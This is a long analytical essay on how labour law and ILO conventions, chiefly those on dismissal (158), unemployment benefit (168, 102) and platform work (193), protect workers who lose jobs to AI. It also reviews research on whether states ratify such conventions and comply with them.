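AI regulation and labour law overlap where an AI rule protects workers. Illinois, for example, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring and other employment decisions. A federal ban on state AI regulation threatens such laws even if it isn't aimed at labour protection. The overlap could grow if governments come to believe that national power depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on who builds it. They would then see a duty to consult staff before automating their work, or a tax on automated tasks, as a handicap. There is little sign of this yet, since supporters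 of the American ban spoke mostly of developers and innovation.

China's example suggests that a government can treat AI regulation and labour law separately. China had relaxed its draft rules for AI companies but still held employers to its dismissal law. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a ruling, as a model for other cases, on a man who had collected map data by hand. His employer had switched to AI, abolished his department and dismissed him, arguing that circumstances had changed so much that it could no longer honour his contract. The arbitrators found that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not make the worker bear the consequences. The ruling applied existing law, however, and other Chinese employers may comply with that law less readily than a company before an arbitration panel.

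### Where governments have tightened the rules

Britain's Employment Rights Act is the largest recent increase in employment protection in a rich country. From January 2027, employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of the current two years. This will help recent hires whose employer wants to replace them, but not graduates who cannot find a first job. The government justified the Act by pointing to insecure work and low living standards in Britain, and went ahead without an agreement from neighbouring countries to do the same.

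Much of the other tightening concerns people who find work through apps. The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to introduce rules that help determine whether such a person is an employee. Workers also gain a right to information about the automated systems that manage them and can contest those systems' decisions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Human review is the closest thing to unfair dismissal protection for a driver whose account an algorithm has closed. The directive also works as an agreement among competitors, since all 27 countries must meet the same minimum by the same date. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission was still urging them to act.

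Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* reports that Mexico has extended social security and other protections to some full-time platform workers, and that protests by Indian delivery workers led their government to restrict promises of ten-minute delivery. Argentina's new law, by contrast, treats platform couriers as independent. A platform cannot serve Mexican customers with couriers in Argentina, so governments have more freedom to raise standards for local services like delivery than for call centres. This may be one reason why so much of the recent tightening, including the ILO's Convention 193, concerns platform work.

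Office workers have gained less. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that the platform directive, the AI Act and European data protection law together leave gaps in ordinary employment. For example, a system can respect everyone's privacy and still set unreasonable targets. The European Commission hoped to adopt a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on managing workers by algorithm, in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to give unions a right to bargain over the design and introduction of such systems, because telling staff shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

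They cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consultation with workers improved job quality without sacrificing the productivity gains. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but if the result held more widely, a government could require consultation without making its employers less competitive, and would not need to wait for other countries. The political mood may matter more than the evidence. Finunions' *Komission työohjelma painottaa edelleen kilpailukykyä ja sääntelyn purkamista* (2026), from the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, describes a European Commission work programme that still emphasises competitiveness and deregulation and has few binding proposals for employees.

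American lawmakers have mostly tried to find out how many jobs AI is replacing. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill to make large companies report every quarter on AI-related layoffs and on jobs left unfilled because of AI. The figure for unfilled jobs would be more valuable, because much of the harm so far seems to come from reduced hiring. A reporting duty doesn't directly protect anyone's job, and employers have an incentive to blame something other than AI. But reporting costs honest employers little, so competition between countries gives governments little reason to avoid requiring it.

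### What it would take to detect a race

These examples cannot show whether a race to the bottom is under way, because any selection that includes prominent laws strengthening and weakening protection will show movement in both directions. A race might be happening among smaller countries with large outsourcing industries, through changes to regulations or inspections that the international press does not report.

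Detecting a race to the bottom would require a record of every change to labour protection in a fixed group of countries, including years with no changes. Researchers would need to score employment protection, collective labour rights and income support separately, because India's codes strengthened some protections while weakening others. They would also need to record both when a government made each decision and when the rule took effect. Otherwise, India's layoff threshold would look like a response to AI, although Parliament approved it in 2020. The record would also need to include inspections, court rulings and bills that governments proposed and then dropped, since dropped bills are among the few signs of regulatory chill.

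Digital Policy Alert, a public database, already does something similar for technology policy. It records each measure's date, the body responsible, the kind of rule and the economic activity affected. However, its entry *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the law under design and testing standards for AI development, so someone searching for changes to labour law would not find the delay to safeguards in hiring.

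The record would then have to be matched with data on AI displacement. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI’s Impact on Jobs*, report that participants at a Brussels workshop prioritised four measures: vacancies for junior staff, AI use by occupation, changes in how companies are organised, and labour's share of national income. AI companies hold the best data on use, and Goodger and Wierzbicka want the law to give researchers access to it.

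With both sets of data, researchers could test directly for a race to the bottom. If the Philippines made call-centre staff easier to dismiss, researchers could check whether India and other countries selling the same services did the same within a few years while countries without such an industry did not. That pattern would help to rule out a shared cause such as a recession. A stronger response where AI had already cut hiring would suggest that displacement was adding to the pressure to weaken protection.

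## What the conventions say about jobs lost to technology

Four ILO conventions are relevant to a worker who loses a job to AI. Convention 158 restricts dismissal, Conventions 168 and 102 set minimum unemployment benefits, and Convention 193, which the ILO's Conference adopted in June 2026, covers work through digital platforms. The first three predate the World Wide Web, but Convention 158 has rules for dismissals for technological reasons.

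### Convention 158 and 300 support staff

The preamble to the ILO's *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982 (No. 158)* cites recent "technological changes" as one reason for new rules. Under the convention, an employer may dismiss a worker only for a valid reason related to the worker's capacity or conduct, or to the operational requirements of the business. Union membership, pregnancy and filing a complaint against the employer are not valid reasons.

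Suppose that a company in a state that has ratified the convention wants to replace 300 customer-support staff with AI. Cheaper software will normally qualify as an operational requirement, so the company may go ahead, but it has to follow a procedure:

1. It tells the workers' representatives in good time why it is planning the dismissals, how many people and which kinds of job they affect, and when they will happen.
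2. It consults the representatives as early as possible on ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals, or to soften their effects, for example by finding people other work.
3. It sends the labour authority its reasons in writing, a minimum period before anyone leaves. National law sets the period.
4. It gives each worker reasonable notice, or pay instead.
5. Each worker receives severance pay, unemployment benefit or a mixture of the two.
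6. Anyone who thinks the dismissal unjustified can appeal to a court, tribunal or arbitrator.

The right to appeal against dismissal is limited. A tribunal must be able to decide whether AI was the real reason for the dismissals or a pretext for, say, removing union organisers. But each state decides how far the tribunal may also judge whether that reason justified the dismissals. Consultation need not end in agreement. A state that pays unemployment benefit can comply without requiring any severance pay.

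Some of the 300 workers may have no protection. A state can exclude people on fixed-term contracts, on probation or in short casual jobs, although it must stop employers from using fixed-term contracts to evade the rules. It can also limit the duties to consult and notify to dismissals above a certain number or share of the workforce. Dismissing 300 people at once would exceed most such thresholds, but a company that replaced its staff five at a time might stay below them.

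The duty to consult starts only when the employer contemplates dismissals, and by then it may already have bought the software. Recommendation 166, the convention's non-binding companion, calls for employers to consult workers earlier, before a major change in technology that is likely to lead to job losses (cited in ITCILO's *Normative Webinar*, 2025, a set of slides from the ILO's training centre). Staff could still influence the choice of system at that stage, and Aloisi and De Stefano want European law to guarantee that they can.

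In a state that has not ratified the convention, the same company owes its staff whatever national law requires. In the United States, federal law requires 60 days' notice for most layoffs of this size, but not a valid reason or severance pay. The Philippines has not ratified the convention either, but its Labor Code requires employers who dismiss workers because of "labor-saving devices" to give the worker and the labour department a month's notice and to pay at least one month's wages for each year of service. A Filipino support worker with eight years in the job would get at least eight months' pay, while someone in a ratifying state might get only unemployment benefit.

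The Philippines is not unusual in this. The ILO's Committee of Experts observed in 2008 that many more countries apply the convention's basic principles than have ratified it. China has not ratified it either, but arbitrators in Beijing went beyond it when they decided that a company's own choice to adopt AI did not justify a dismissal. A country's current level of protection is therefore a poor indicator of whether it has ratified. Ratification is supposed to matter later, when a government wants to reduce that protection.

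### Why so few states have ratified it

Convention 158 had 37 ratifications in December 2025, according to ITCILO, or about a fifth of the ILO's members. France, Spain and Australia are parties, but the United States, Germany, Britain, Japan and China are not. *ILO Convention C158*, a country-by-country list kept by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), also shows Argentina as a non-party. India and the Philippines compete for much of the world's outsourced office work, which gives them the most reason to undercut each other over support jobs, and neither is bound by the convention's rules on dismissal.

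Employers object to having to justify each dismissal, because it limits their freedom to run the business. They also want governments to be able to exclude more groups of workers after ratifying. Convention 158 makes this difficult, because a state has to list most of its special exclusions in its first report to the ILO. Finally, employers accuse the Committee of Experts of interpreting the convention without regard to what they need. They make a similar complaint about the right to strike, but Convention 158 is much more explicit about dismissal than Convention 87 is about strikes.

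Another reason for governments to stay out is that ratification binds their successors. In 2005 France introduced a contract that let small firms dismiss employees without giving a reason during their first two years in the job. The convention allows a qualifying period only if it is "of reasonable duration", and in 2008 France's highest civil court held that two years was too long. France abolished the contract that year. Britain's current two-year wait for protection against unfair dismissal might well fail the same test, but its new six-month period would have a better chance of passing.

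Brazil ratified the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention (No. 158) in 1995 and gave notice of withdrawal the following year. Its courts then spent more than 25 years considering whether the president could withdraw without Congress's approval.

A state cannot normally leave so quickly, because Convention 158 allows withdrawal only during one year in every ten. The latest such year ended on 23 November 2026, and any party that did not give notice by then is bound until at least November 2035. This is a more serious commitment than the ILO's lack of penalties might suggest, because it covers the years when AI displacement could tempt governments to make dismissal easier. However, only a minority of states have ratified the convention.

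Even those states could weaken their laws a long way without breaking the convention, since many of them now protect workers well beyond its minimum. Convention 158 would not have stopped India from raising its layoff threshold, because it requires employers only to notify the authorities, not to get their permission. It also expressly allows severance to come from a fund that employers pay into, which is how Argentina's new accounts basically work. The convention would still limit a race to the bottom among ratifying states, because abolishing notice or letting employers dismiss long-serving staff for no reason would breach it.

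The ILO has never settled whether Convention 158 is up to date. A working party that reviewed the ILO's older standards ended in 2002 without reaching a conclusion on it. The ILO's ratification campaigns concentrate on conventions it has classed as up to date, so Convention 158 has had little help in attracting new parties.

### Unemployment benefit: Conventions 168 and 102

The 300 support staff will need an income after their notice ends. Convention 158 mentions benefits but does not fix their level. The ILO's *Convention concerning Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment* (1988), number 168, sets a minimum. Social Protection and Human Rights' *Employment Promotion and Protection Against Unemployment Convention, 1988 (No. 168)*, a summary on a social security law website, gives it as 50 per cent of the reference wage, normally the worker's previous earnings. States must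 also coordinate benefits with employment policy, so that the system helps people back into work.

Convention 102, from 1952, is broader and less generous. It sets minimum standards for nine risks, including sickness, old age and unemployment. The ILO's *Campaign Overview* calls it the only international treaty to treat social security as a whole. Its minimum unemployment benefit is 45 per cent of earnings for a worker with a dependent spouse and two children.

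The two conventions also differ in how long a state must pay the benefit. Convention 168 allows a state to stop after 26 weeks, by which time a support worker with such a family who earned 2,000 a month will have received at least 6,000. Convention 102 allows a state with an ordinary insurance scheme to stop after 13 weeks, when the same worker will have received about 2,700. Neither sum would support a family through a long retraining course, though governments are free to pay more.

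Convention 168 can help people who have not been dismissed from a job. Article 26 lists ten groups of job seekers who tend to fall outside unemployment insurance and requires states to provide benefits to at least three of them. The groups include young people who have finished their studies and people who used to be self-employed, so the article could help both a graduate programmer and a translator whose clients have switched to software. But each government chooses which groups to cover, and it could choose released prisoners, returning migrants and divorced people instead.

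Hardly any state has accepted these duties. An encyclopedia article, *Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment Convention, 1988*, lists eight ratifications by February 2024: Albania, Belgium, Brazil, Finland, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of these countries already had well-developed benefit systems. More than 60 states have ratified Convention 102, but a state has to accept only three of its nine branches, which need not include unemployment. Far fewer governments than that total have therefore promised to support people who lose their jobs.

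If Felbermayr and colleagues are right that a country's best level of benefits does not depend on its neighbours' levels, competition explains little of this reluctance. Cost is a simpler explanation, because a poor country with a large informal economy may be unable to collect contributions from most workers, and neither convention provides funding.

### Convention 193: protection from the algorithm

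The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), number 193, was negotiated with companies such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps in mind, but it applies to any business that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work, whether in person or online. It covers both employees and the self-employed. A state may exclude limited categories of platform or worker if they raise special problems, but it must first consult employers and unions and then explain the exclusion to the ILO.

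Delegates disagreed at the start about whether to have a binding treaty. *Is this a giant leap in the making* (2025), by CICOPA, an international organisation of cooperatives, reports that they voted 1,480 to 1,064 in June 2025 to draft a convention together with a recommendation. (Committee votes at the Conference are weighted so that governments, employers and workers count equally, which is why the numbers are so large.) A year later the final text passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Those figures count individual delegates, so they do not show how many countries had doubts.

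China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa were among the governments that voted in favour, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The United States and New Zealand voted against, while Britain and India abstained. The American representative said that in such a varied and fast-changing business "overly rigid rules hinder innovation" and hurt the workers they are meant to help. India's abstention may matter more than the American vote because so many people there work through platforms.

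The text that won such a large majority is full of words like "appropriate" and "preferably". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that employers' and workers' spokespersons settled several of the most contested articles in private with the committee's chair, including those on the responsible use of automated systems, the review of decisions and the closing of workers' accounts. Governments had less chance to put their views on record, so courts have little except the wording to guide them.

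The new rights mostly concern algorithmic management, the use of software to assign tasks, set pay, rate workers or remove them. Before people start work, a platform must tell them and their representatives that it uses such software and how far the software affects their working conditions and access to work. If an automated decision seriously harms a worker's conditions or access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If the decision withholds pay, suspends or closes an account, or ends the engagement, the worker can also ask for a review.

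The convention is less clear than many summaries suggest about whether a human must carry out that review. It calls for a review "as appropriate" and for "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to look at the facts, hear the worker's side and reverse the decision, since a second automated check would repeat the first one's mistakes. This reading is sensible, but De Stefano assisted the Workers' Group in the negotiations and wrote a draft convention for the International Trade Union Confederation. A platform could argue that it complies if a member of staff supervises the software that handles the reviews.

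Pay and social security depend heavily on employment status. Platforms must pay everyone what they are owed, in full and on time. Employees must also receive at least any applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, but states need only consider extending this to the self-employed. Platform workers must have social security on terms no worse than those of other workers with the same status. A country where self-employed people have no unemployment insurance can therefore comply without providing it to self-employed couriers. But the convention requires states to ensure that platforms classify people correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work, so some couriers could be reclassified as employees and gain better protection.

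Under the convention, the law of the country where the person works should "preferably" apply to work that crosses borders. This makes it harder for a platform to choose a convenient foreign law in its contracts. Platforms still have an incentive to look for cheaper protection, because if one country's rules are expensive, they can offer their online tasks to people in a country that has not ratified the convention.

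Convention 193 is not yet in force. It takes effect twelve months after two states register their ratifications, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. Ratification campaigns are at an early stage. BWI's *Mauritius*, from a global federation of building workers' unions, describes Mauritian union leaders meeting their labour minister in September 2026 to press for ratification. According to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, a note from an employment law firm, American ratification is unlikely and many European countries are more promising. The European Union's Platform Work Directive already covers some of the same ground, so ratifying would require relatively little of EU governments.

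### Managing workers and replacing them

None of this prevents a platform or its customers from replacing workers with AI. De Stefano gives the example of a driver who suddenly receives fewer trips. Under the convention, the platform should explain whether the driver's ratings, cancellations or location caused the drop. A freelance translator, however, may receive fewer jobs because clients have started to use ChatGPT, as happened to many of the freelancers Betai and Chen studied. In that case, the platform's software has made no decision about the translator to explain or review, and the convention gives the translator no right to the lost work.

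The same is true if a ride-hailing company replaces its drivers with self-driving cars. The convention forbids a platform to close accounts on "discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds". De Stefano would count arbitrary or manifestly unreasonable closures as unlawful, but a company that can carry passengers more cheaply without drivers is not acting arbitrarily. Convention 158 would not protect self-employed drivers either, because it covers only employed people.

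By contrast, Convention 158 may protect the 300 support staff when their employer replaces them, but Convention 193 applies to them only if they find their work through a platform. An ordinary employer can use software to rate them, set their targets and select them for dismissal without having to give them the explanation that Convention 193 would require for a courier.

### Prospects for a convention on AI

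A convention that closed these gaps would have to cover all employers and address both the decision to automate and the use of software to manage people. Union proposals have so far gone further on management by software than on automation. De Stefano's draft for the International Trade Union Confederation contained detailed procedures for consulting and bargaining with workers over automated systems and for assessing the systems' effects. The final text of Convention 193 instead requires states to ensure "responsible use" of such systems, consistent with fundamental rights at work. Since collective bargaining is one of those rights, De Stefano argues that states must still promote bargaining over algorithms, but the convention sets out no procedure for it.

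Employers would probably resist a wider treaty, because a duty to bargain before automating would restrict their management decisions more than Convention 158 does, and they have opposed that convention for decades. The American argument about innovation would also be stronger for AI in general than it was for delivery apps.

The ILO's planned surveys could still lead to new standards. According to ITCILO's *Engaging in the Modernized ILO Normative System for Social Justice* (2025), the Committee of Experts was to survey dismissal law worldwide in 2026, including in states that have not ratified Convention 158, for the Conference to discuss in 2027. The questionnaire covers employers' duty to consult before introducing technology that is likely to eliminate jobs, and obstacles to ratification. The results will go to the group of governments, employers and workers that reviews the ILO's standards.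 That group can recommend new standards where it finds a gap, as it has done for apprenticeships and biological hazards. A similar survey in 2029 will examine why states have not ratified Convention 168 or the unemployment part of Convention 102.

New standards take a long time, however. The ILO's first paper on platform work, by De Stefano, appeared in 2016, ten years before Convention 193. At that pace, an AI convention begun after the 2027 discussion would be ready in about 2037, and countries would still have to ratify it.

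## Ratification and compliance: what the data show

A convention on AI would protect workers only if governments ratified it and then complied with it. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly for the ILO's fundamental, or "core", conventions on union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. Fear of foreign competition seems to explain less about ratification than the ILO's founders would have expected. Ratification changes laws more readily than workplace practices.

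### Why governments ratify

The ILO's first convention, adopted in 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day. Five countries ratified it within three years, but progress then stalled, largely because the big industrial countries were waiting for each other. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2011), in *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*, quote a 1925 debate in the British Parliament. Thomas Shaw, minister of labour the year before, said that France would ratify as soon as Germany did, and that Belgium would if it could be sure of Britain, France and Germany. His successor, Arthur Steel-Maitland, wanted the leading countries to ratify "as far as possible, concurrently". Both were describing a stag hunt, in which each country will keep a standard if it is confident that the others will. Shaw also appealed to pride, saying that Britain had once led Europe in labour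 conditions and that he now blushed when he met his foreign colleagues.

A government may ratify after its rivals do, because their ratification makes its own less risky, or after its peers do, because it wants their respect. In 1925 Britain's rivals and peers were mostly the same countries, so the two motives are hard to tell apart. Decolonisation made them easier to distinguish, because a West African state may now sell the same goods as a South-East Asian one but mainly meet its own neighbours in regional organisations.

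Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi used this difference to study how 187 countries ratified seven core conventions between 1960 and 1999. For each country, they calculated two measures of other countries' ratifications in the previous five years. One gives more weight to countries with a similar mix of exports, and the other to countries that belong to many of the same international organisations. They then estimated how each measure changes the chance that a country that has not yet ratified a convention will do so in a given year, allowing for its income, population, political system and legal tradition.

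Peers' ratifications mattered for five of the seven conventions. On these estimates, a rise of one standard deviation in peers' recent ratifications made a country about 60 per cent more likely to ratify the discrimination convention in a given year, and about three times as likely to ratify the one on the minimum age for work. Rivals' ratifications mattered only for the 1957 convention on forced labour, where a similar rise was associated with a likelihood of ratification about 25 per cent higher. For Convention 87, on freedom of association, neither had a detectable effect. Sharing a language, religion or colonial past made no difference, so governments seem to be influenced by the governments they deal with.

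The case for imitation over competition is less settled than these figures suggest. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi sorted exports into only 12 sectors, and in a later study Koenig-Archibugi and Guasti criticised such broad groupings for treating countries that sell different things as competitors. Countries that belong to many of the same organisations may also share donors and advisers who press them to ratify. According to Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, the 2014 published version of Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's study found that ratification by economic partners matters as well as ratification by peers.

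*The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions* (Chau and Kanbur, 2001) had already found that ratification spreads. It covered four core conventions and 97 countries from 1950 to 1992. Income, openness to trade and education did not explain which countries ratified, but legal tradition did. Countries with Scandinavian legal systems were the most likely to ratify, and those with socialist systems the least. For the conventions on collective bargaining and forced labour, a country was also more likely to ratify when more of its reference group had done so. This was true whether countries were grouped by exports, level of development or region, so the result does not show whether countries were following rivals or peers. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, for instance, are neighbours with similar exports, so they are both. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's results suggest that countries followed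 peers on collective bargaining and rivals on forced labour.

Forced labour may stand out because it can make exports cheaper. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi cite research linking it to an advantage in goods made by unskilled workers. A government that would lose that advantage has good reason to check what its competitors have signed.

### Why ratifying countries differ from the rest

Comparing countries that have ratified a convention with those that have not can be badly misleading about what the convention achieves. Chau and Kanbur's model shows why. In it, each government has a level of protection it would choose if the ILO did not exist. A government loses by falling short of the ILO's standard, and loses more if it has ratified. But ratifying also brings a fixed benefit, such as technical assistance.

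Suppose an ILO convention sets a standard of protection of 10. Without ratifying, country A would choose 8 and country B would choose 4. Ratifying would move each country halfway towards the standard and impose a loss equal to a quarter of the square of its original gap, which is 1 for A and 9 for B. If the benefit of ratifying is worth 2, A ratifies and B does not. The convention then raises protection in A by 1, from 8 to 9. An observer who compared A with B, where protection is still 4, might credit the convention with a gain of 5. If B had ratified, its protection would have risen by 3.

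Other biases make ratification look harmful. A government with a poor record may ratify to improve its image, in which case bad conditions lead to ratification and not the reverse. Ratification also brings scrutiny. Suppose a country commits ten kinds of violation and outsiders hear about three. After ratification it commits eight, but unions and ILO experts now expose four. Conditions have improved, but more kinds of violation are on record. The index of collective labour rights described earlier is especially prone to this bias because it draws partly on ILO committees' reports.

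### Does ratification help workers?

The most discouraging evidence comes from *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (Peksen and Blanton, 2017), which used data from 1981 to 2011 on seven core conventions and found that ratification was associated with less respect for workers' rights. They argue that a government can gain a better reputation and easier trade by ratifying, then neglect the standards at home. Ratification may even protect it from criticism that would otherwise have forced it to act.

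Peksen and Blanton did try to account for selection. According to Samwer's *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, they estimated workers' rights and the probability of ratification together, using seemingly unrelated regressions. This allows for the possibility that unmeasured factors, such as a government's wish to please foreign lenders, affect both. But it does not by itself show whether ratification affects workers' rights or the reverse. To show that, researchers need a factor that makes a country more likely to ratify without otherwise affecting how it treats workers, and such factors are rare. The method also doesn't correct for violations that come to light only because of ratification.

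Samwer used data on law and practice in 132 countries over the same years to test whether conventions worked better after 1998, when the ILO began to concentrate on promoting a short list of core principles. Overall they did not, and their association with labour rights remained negative. The exception was countries in transition to democracy, where conventions could have positive effects. Samwer's explanation is that unions, parties and protesters there are free enough to use a treaty against their own government and still have a good deal to demand.

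Ma's study of 177 states from 1985 to 2012 makes a more careful comparison. It compares each of 23 countries that became parties to both Convention 87 and Convention 98, the convention on collective bargaining, with similar countries that had the same ratification history until then. The countries are matched on income, trade, foreign investment, democracy, human rights and other characteristics. The study measures how much more labour rights changed in the ratifying country than in its matches, so strong protections that a country already had are not counted as an effect of ratification.

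Labour law improved after ratification, by about as much as the difference between a code that bars industrial workers from unions and one that admits them. From about the fourth year, the gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Labour practices did not improve, but they did not clearly get worse either.

Selection could still explain part of the gain in law. A new government may ratify the conventions and rewrite the labour code as part of one programme, and matching countries on past conditions does not account for such plans. Ma repeated the analysis without the tenth of countries that had the strongest labour rights and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a few of those countries produced the finding, but reforming governments elsewhere could still explain part of it.

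Peksen and Blanton's claim that ratification harms workers looks doubtful, because Ma's comparison does not show the same harm and greater scrutiny could make conditions look worse even where they had improved. But Ma's study is not a direct replication, since it covers only union rights and countries that ratified fairly late. The weaker claim that ratification alone rarely improves practice is better supported, because none of the three studies found a general improvement.

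### Spending and labour costs

Ratification may do more when the duty falls on the government itself. In *The International Labor Organization and the welfare state*, Strang and Chang (1993) studied social security spending from 1960 to 1980 in 18 rich democracies and 22 poorer countries. Across countries, the correlation between past ratifications and welfare spending was 0.66, but this could just mean that generous countries ratify more. They therefore looked at whether spending grew faster after recent ratifications, allowing for other national characteristics.

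Ratification was linked to higher spending on benefits in the rich democracies, especially those where spending was low and workers had little established role in policymaking. In these countries, an international standard could give politicians who already wanted to expand benefits a respectable argument for it. Ratification had no apparent connection with spending in the poorer countries.

But the timing does not show what caused the increase. Strang and Chang's review of legislative histories found that some governments changed their laws so that they could ratify, while others ratified first. Some ratifications could have had no effect. In 1928, for example, landlocked Luxembourg ratified several conventions on work in the merchant marine.

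A convention can also influence a country that does not ratify it. When Britain declined to ratify the ILO's equal pay convention, campaigners used that decision in a successful push for a new policy. If this happens often, comparing countries that have ratified a convention with those that have not will understate its effect, because both groups change.

Dani Rodrik found in 1996 that the number of conventions a country had ratified helped to explain its labour costs in manufacturing. Ma (2024) lists this in *Reporting Compliance* among the evidence that wages rise after ratification. Chau and Kanbur point out, however, that research of this kind assumes wages don't affect ratification, when countries with high wages may simply ratify more conventions. They also report conflicting findings on exports. The OECD found no link between ratification and export performance, while another study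 found that countries that had ratified certain core conventions exported less.

### When unions can complain

The ILO's supervision may matter more than the ratification that triggers it. According to Ma, a 2021 study by Faradj Koliev, Thomas Sommerer and Jonas Tallberg found that severe restrictions on labour rights became less common after ILO reports exposed violations and other members criticised the governments concerned. That study did not separate law from practice, but Ma does so by comparing two ILO committees.

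The Committee of Experts depends mainly on what governments report about conventions they have ratified. The Committee on Freedom of Association, which the ILO set up in 1951, examines complaints from unions, employers' associations and other governments. These can be against any member state, whether or not it has ratified the conventions on union rights. If the committee takes up a case, it hears from both sides and recommends remedies. In a case about the arrest of labour activists in China, it asked the government for the court records and obtained some of them. Cases usually last two or three years and often produce a report each year.

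Ma argues that this changes what a government has to do to satisfy the ILO. Experts in Geneva can read a new statute, but they can't easily see whether the police still break up union meetings. A local union can tell them, and it has reason to be accurate because it will want the committee to believe its next complaint.

To test this, Ma counted the committee's reports on each country and compared them with changes in its labour rights the following year. The analysis covers more than 3,000 reports and allows for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Each additional report was associated with a gain of about 0.07 points for labour rights in law and 0.11 points for labour rights in practice, on scales that run to about 28. The average country faced about six complaints over the period. If these produced 15 reports, the gain would be about 1 point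 in law and 1.7 in practice. Ma compares the gain in law to abolishing a rule that workers need official permission to form or join a union.

The result for practice is more robust than the result for law, which disappears without the control variables. The result for practice is nearly the same with or without them, and it also holds when Ma leaves out Latin America, the source of a large share of the complaints.

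However, complaints tend to come when conditions are unusually bad, and some recovery would often follow anyway. Suppose a government arrests union leaders during a strike. Its score falls that year, the union complains, and the committee reports. If there is no strike the next year, the score recovers even if the report had no influence. Studies of public criticism face the same problem, since governments attract most criticism when they behave worst. The committees also differ less than Ma suggests, because unions can send comments to the Committee of Experts too. The evidence favours giving unions a way to complain, but the benefit is small and may be smaller than estimated.

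### Enforcement by companies, courts and trading partners

The ILO has used Article 33, its strongest measure, only three times, against Myanmar in 2000 and 2025 and against Belarus in 2023. In the 2026 article on enforcement, Menashe argues that critics who call the organisation toothless overlook that most enforcement now comes from outside it. Importing countries can withdraw market access, large companies can drop a supplier, and courts can overrule a government.

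A common standard discourages undercutting only if everyone interprets it the same way, but each outside enforcer may prefer a version that suits its own interests. Menashe's central claim is that this danger is receding, because these enforcers increasingly use the ILO's conventions, and its committees' interpretations of them, as their benchmark for imposing penalties. They do so even when no law requires it, since a scheme that ignores the ILO looks less legitimate.

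Menashe's clearest evidence comes from court rulings. In a line of cases that began with *Demir v. Turkey* in 2008, the European Court of Human Rights reversed its earlier position and recognised a right to bargain collectively. It relied on ILO standards and was willing to apply them even to states that had not ratified the relevant convention. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights drew on the recommendations of ILO committees to define the right to strike.

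Trade agreements and company codes have also moved towards ILO standards. According to one count that Menashe cites, about 60 per cent of labour provisions in trade agreements then in force referred to ILO conventions or to the ILO's 1998 declaration of core principles. Company codes of conduct used to favour rules on wages, hours and safety over the right to organise, which limits managers' control. More recent codes refer to ILO standards more fully and precisely. The Better Work programme, run by the ILO and the International Finance Corporation, checks conditions in garment factories and gives complying suppliers better access to buyers.

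This is good evidence that outsiders cite the ILO more than they used to, but it doesn't show that workers are better off as a result, since a company can copy a convention into its code of conduct and still buy from the cheapest factory. Menashe describes research that rates Better Work as highly successful but offers no figures on pay, dismissals or union membership.

Some of Menashe's own examples show that a reference to standards can have little effect. Britain's Modern Slavery Act requires large companies to report what they do about forced labour in their supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. Researchers found no substantial change in companies' behaviour. In 2024 Mexico's Supreme Court decided that the Inter-American Court's advisory opinions do not bind Mexican judges, which weakens the 2021 opinion in one of the region's largest economies.

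The ILO's members were also cautious when a new benchmark might have burdened them. In 2022 they added safety at work to the core principles that all members must respect, but agreed that this would not affect their obligations under existing trade agreements. If shared expectations constrained governments as strongly as Menashe suggests, the members would have had less reason to insist on this exception.

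An importing country or clothing company that adopts the ILO's benchmark has a clearer standard, which makes breaches easier to prove, but it must still be willing to penalise them. The country may overlook violations by an ally, and the company may ignore them when its customers aren't paying attention. Menashe is therefore more convincing about the ILO's influence on the content of rules than about its influence on their enforcement.

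### What this means for dismissal and unemployment benefit

Hardly any of this research covers the conventions that would matter most to someone who loses a job to AI. The little that does suggests that competition may be a greater obstacle to ratifying them than to ratifying the core conventions. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi report that Robert Flanagan found countries with high levels of trade less likely to ratify conventions outside the core, but found no such effect for core ones. A likely reason is that employers pay directly for notice and severance, while a promise not to discriminate may cost them little. If so, governments that compete for the same office work may need to ratify Convention 158, on dismissal, at about the same time, much as Steel-Maitland wanted for the eight-hour day.

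For unemployment benefit, wealth and democracy seem to matter more. A 2010 study by W. Kim found that richer and more democratic countries were more likely to ratify the ILO's conventions on it, and that countries in Asia and Latin America were less likely to ratify them than those in Europe and North America. Strang and Chang similarly found that ratification was followed by higher spending only in rich democracies. A convention may help a campaign for better benefits in a country that can afford them, but it is much less likely to help call-centre workers in a country too poor to pay for them.

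The gap between law and practice may be narrower for dismissal and benefits than for union rights. A government can recognise unions in law while still letting employers harass organisers, and the victims may find this hard to prove. A worker who has not received severance pay knows what is missing and can take the employer to court. Ma's finding that ratification improves law but not practice might therefore apply less to Convention 158, at least where courts are quick and cheap. Workers without a contract would still gain little.

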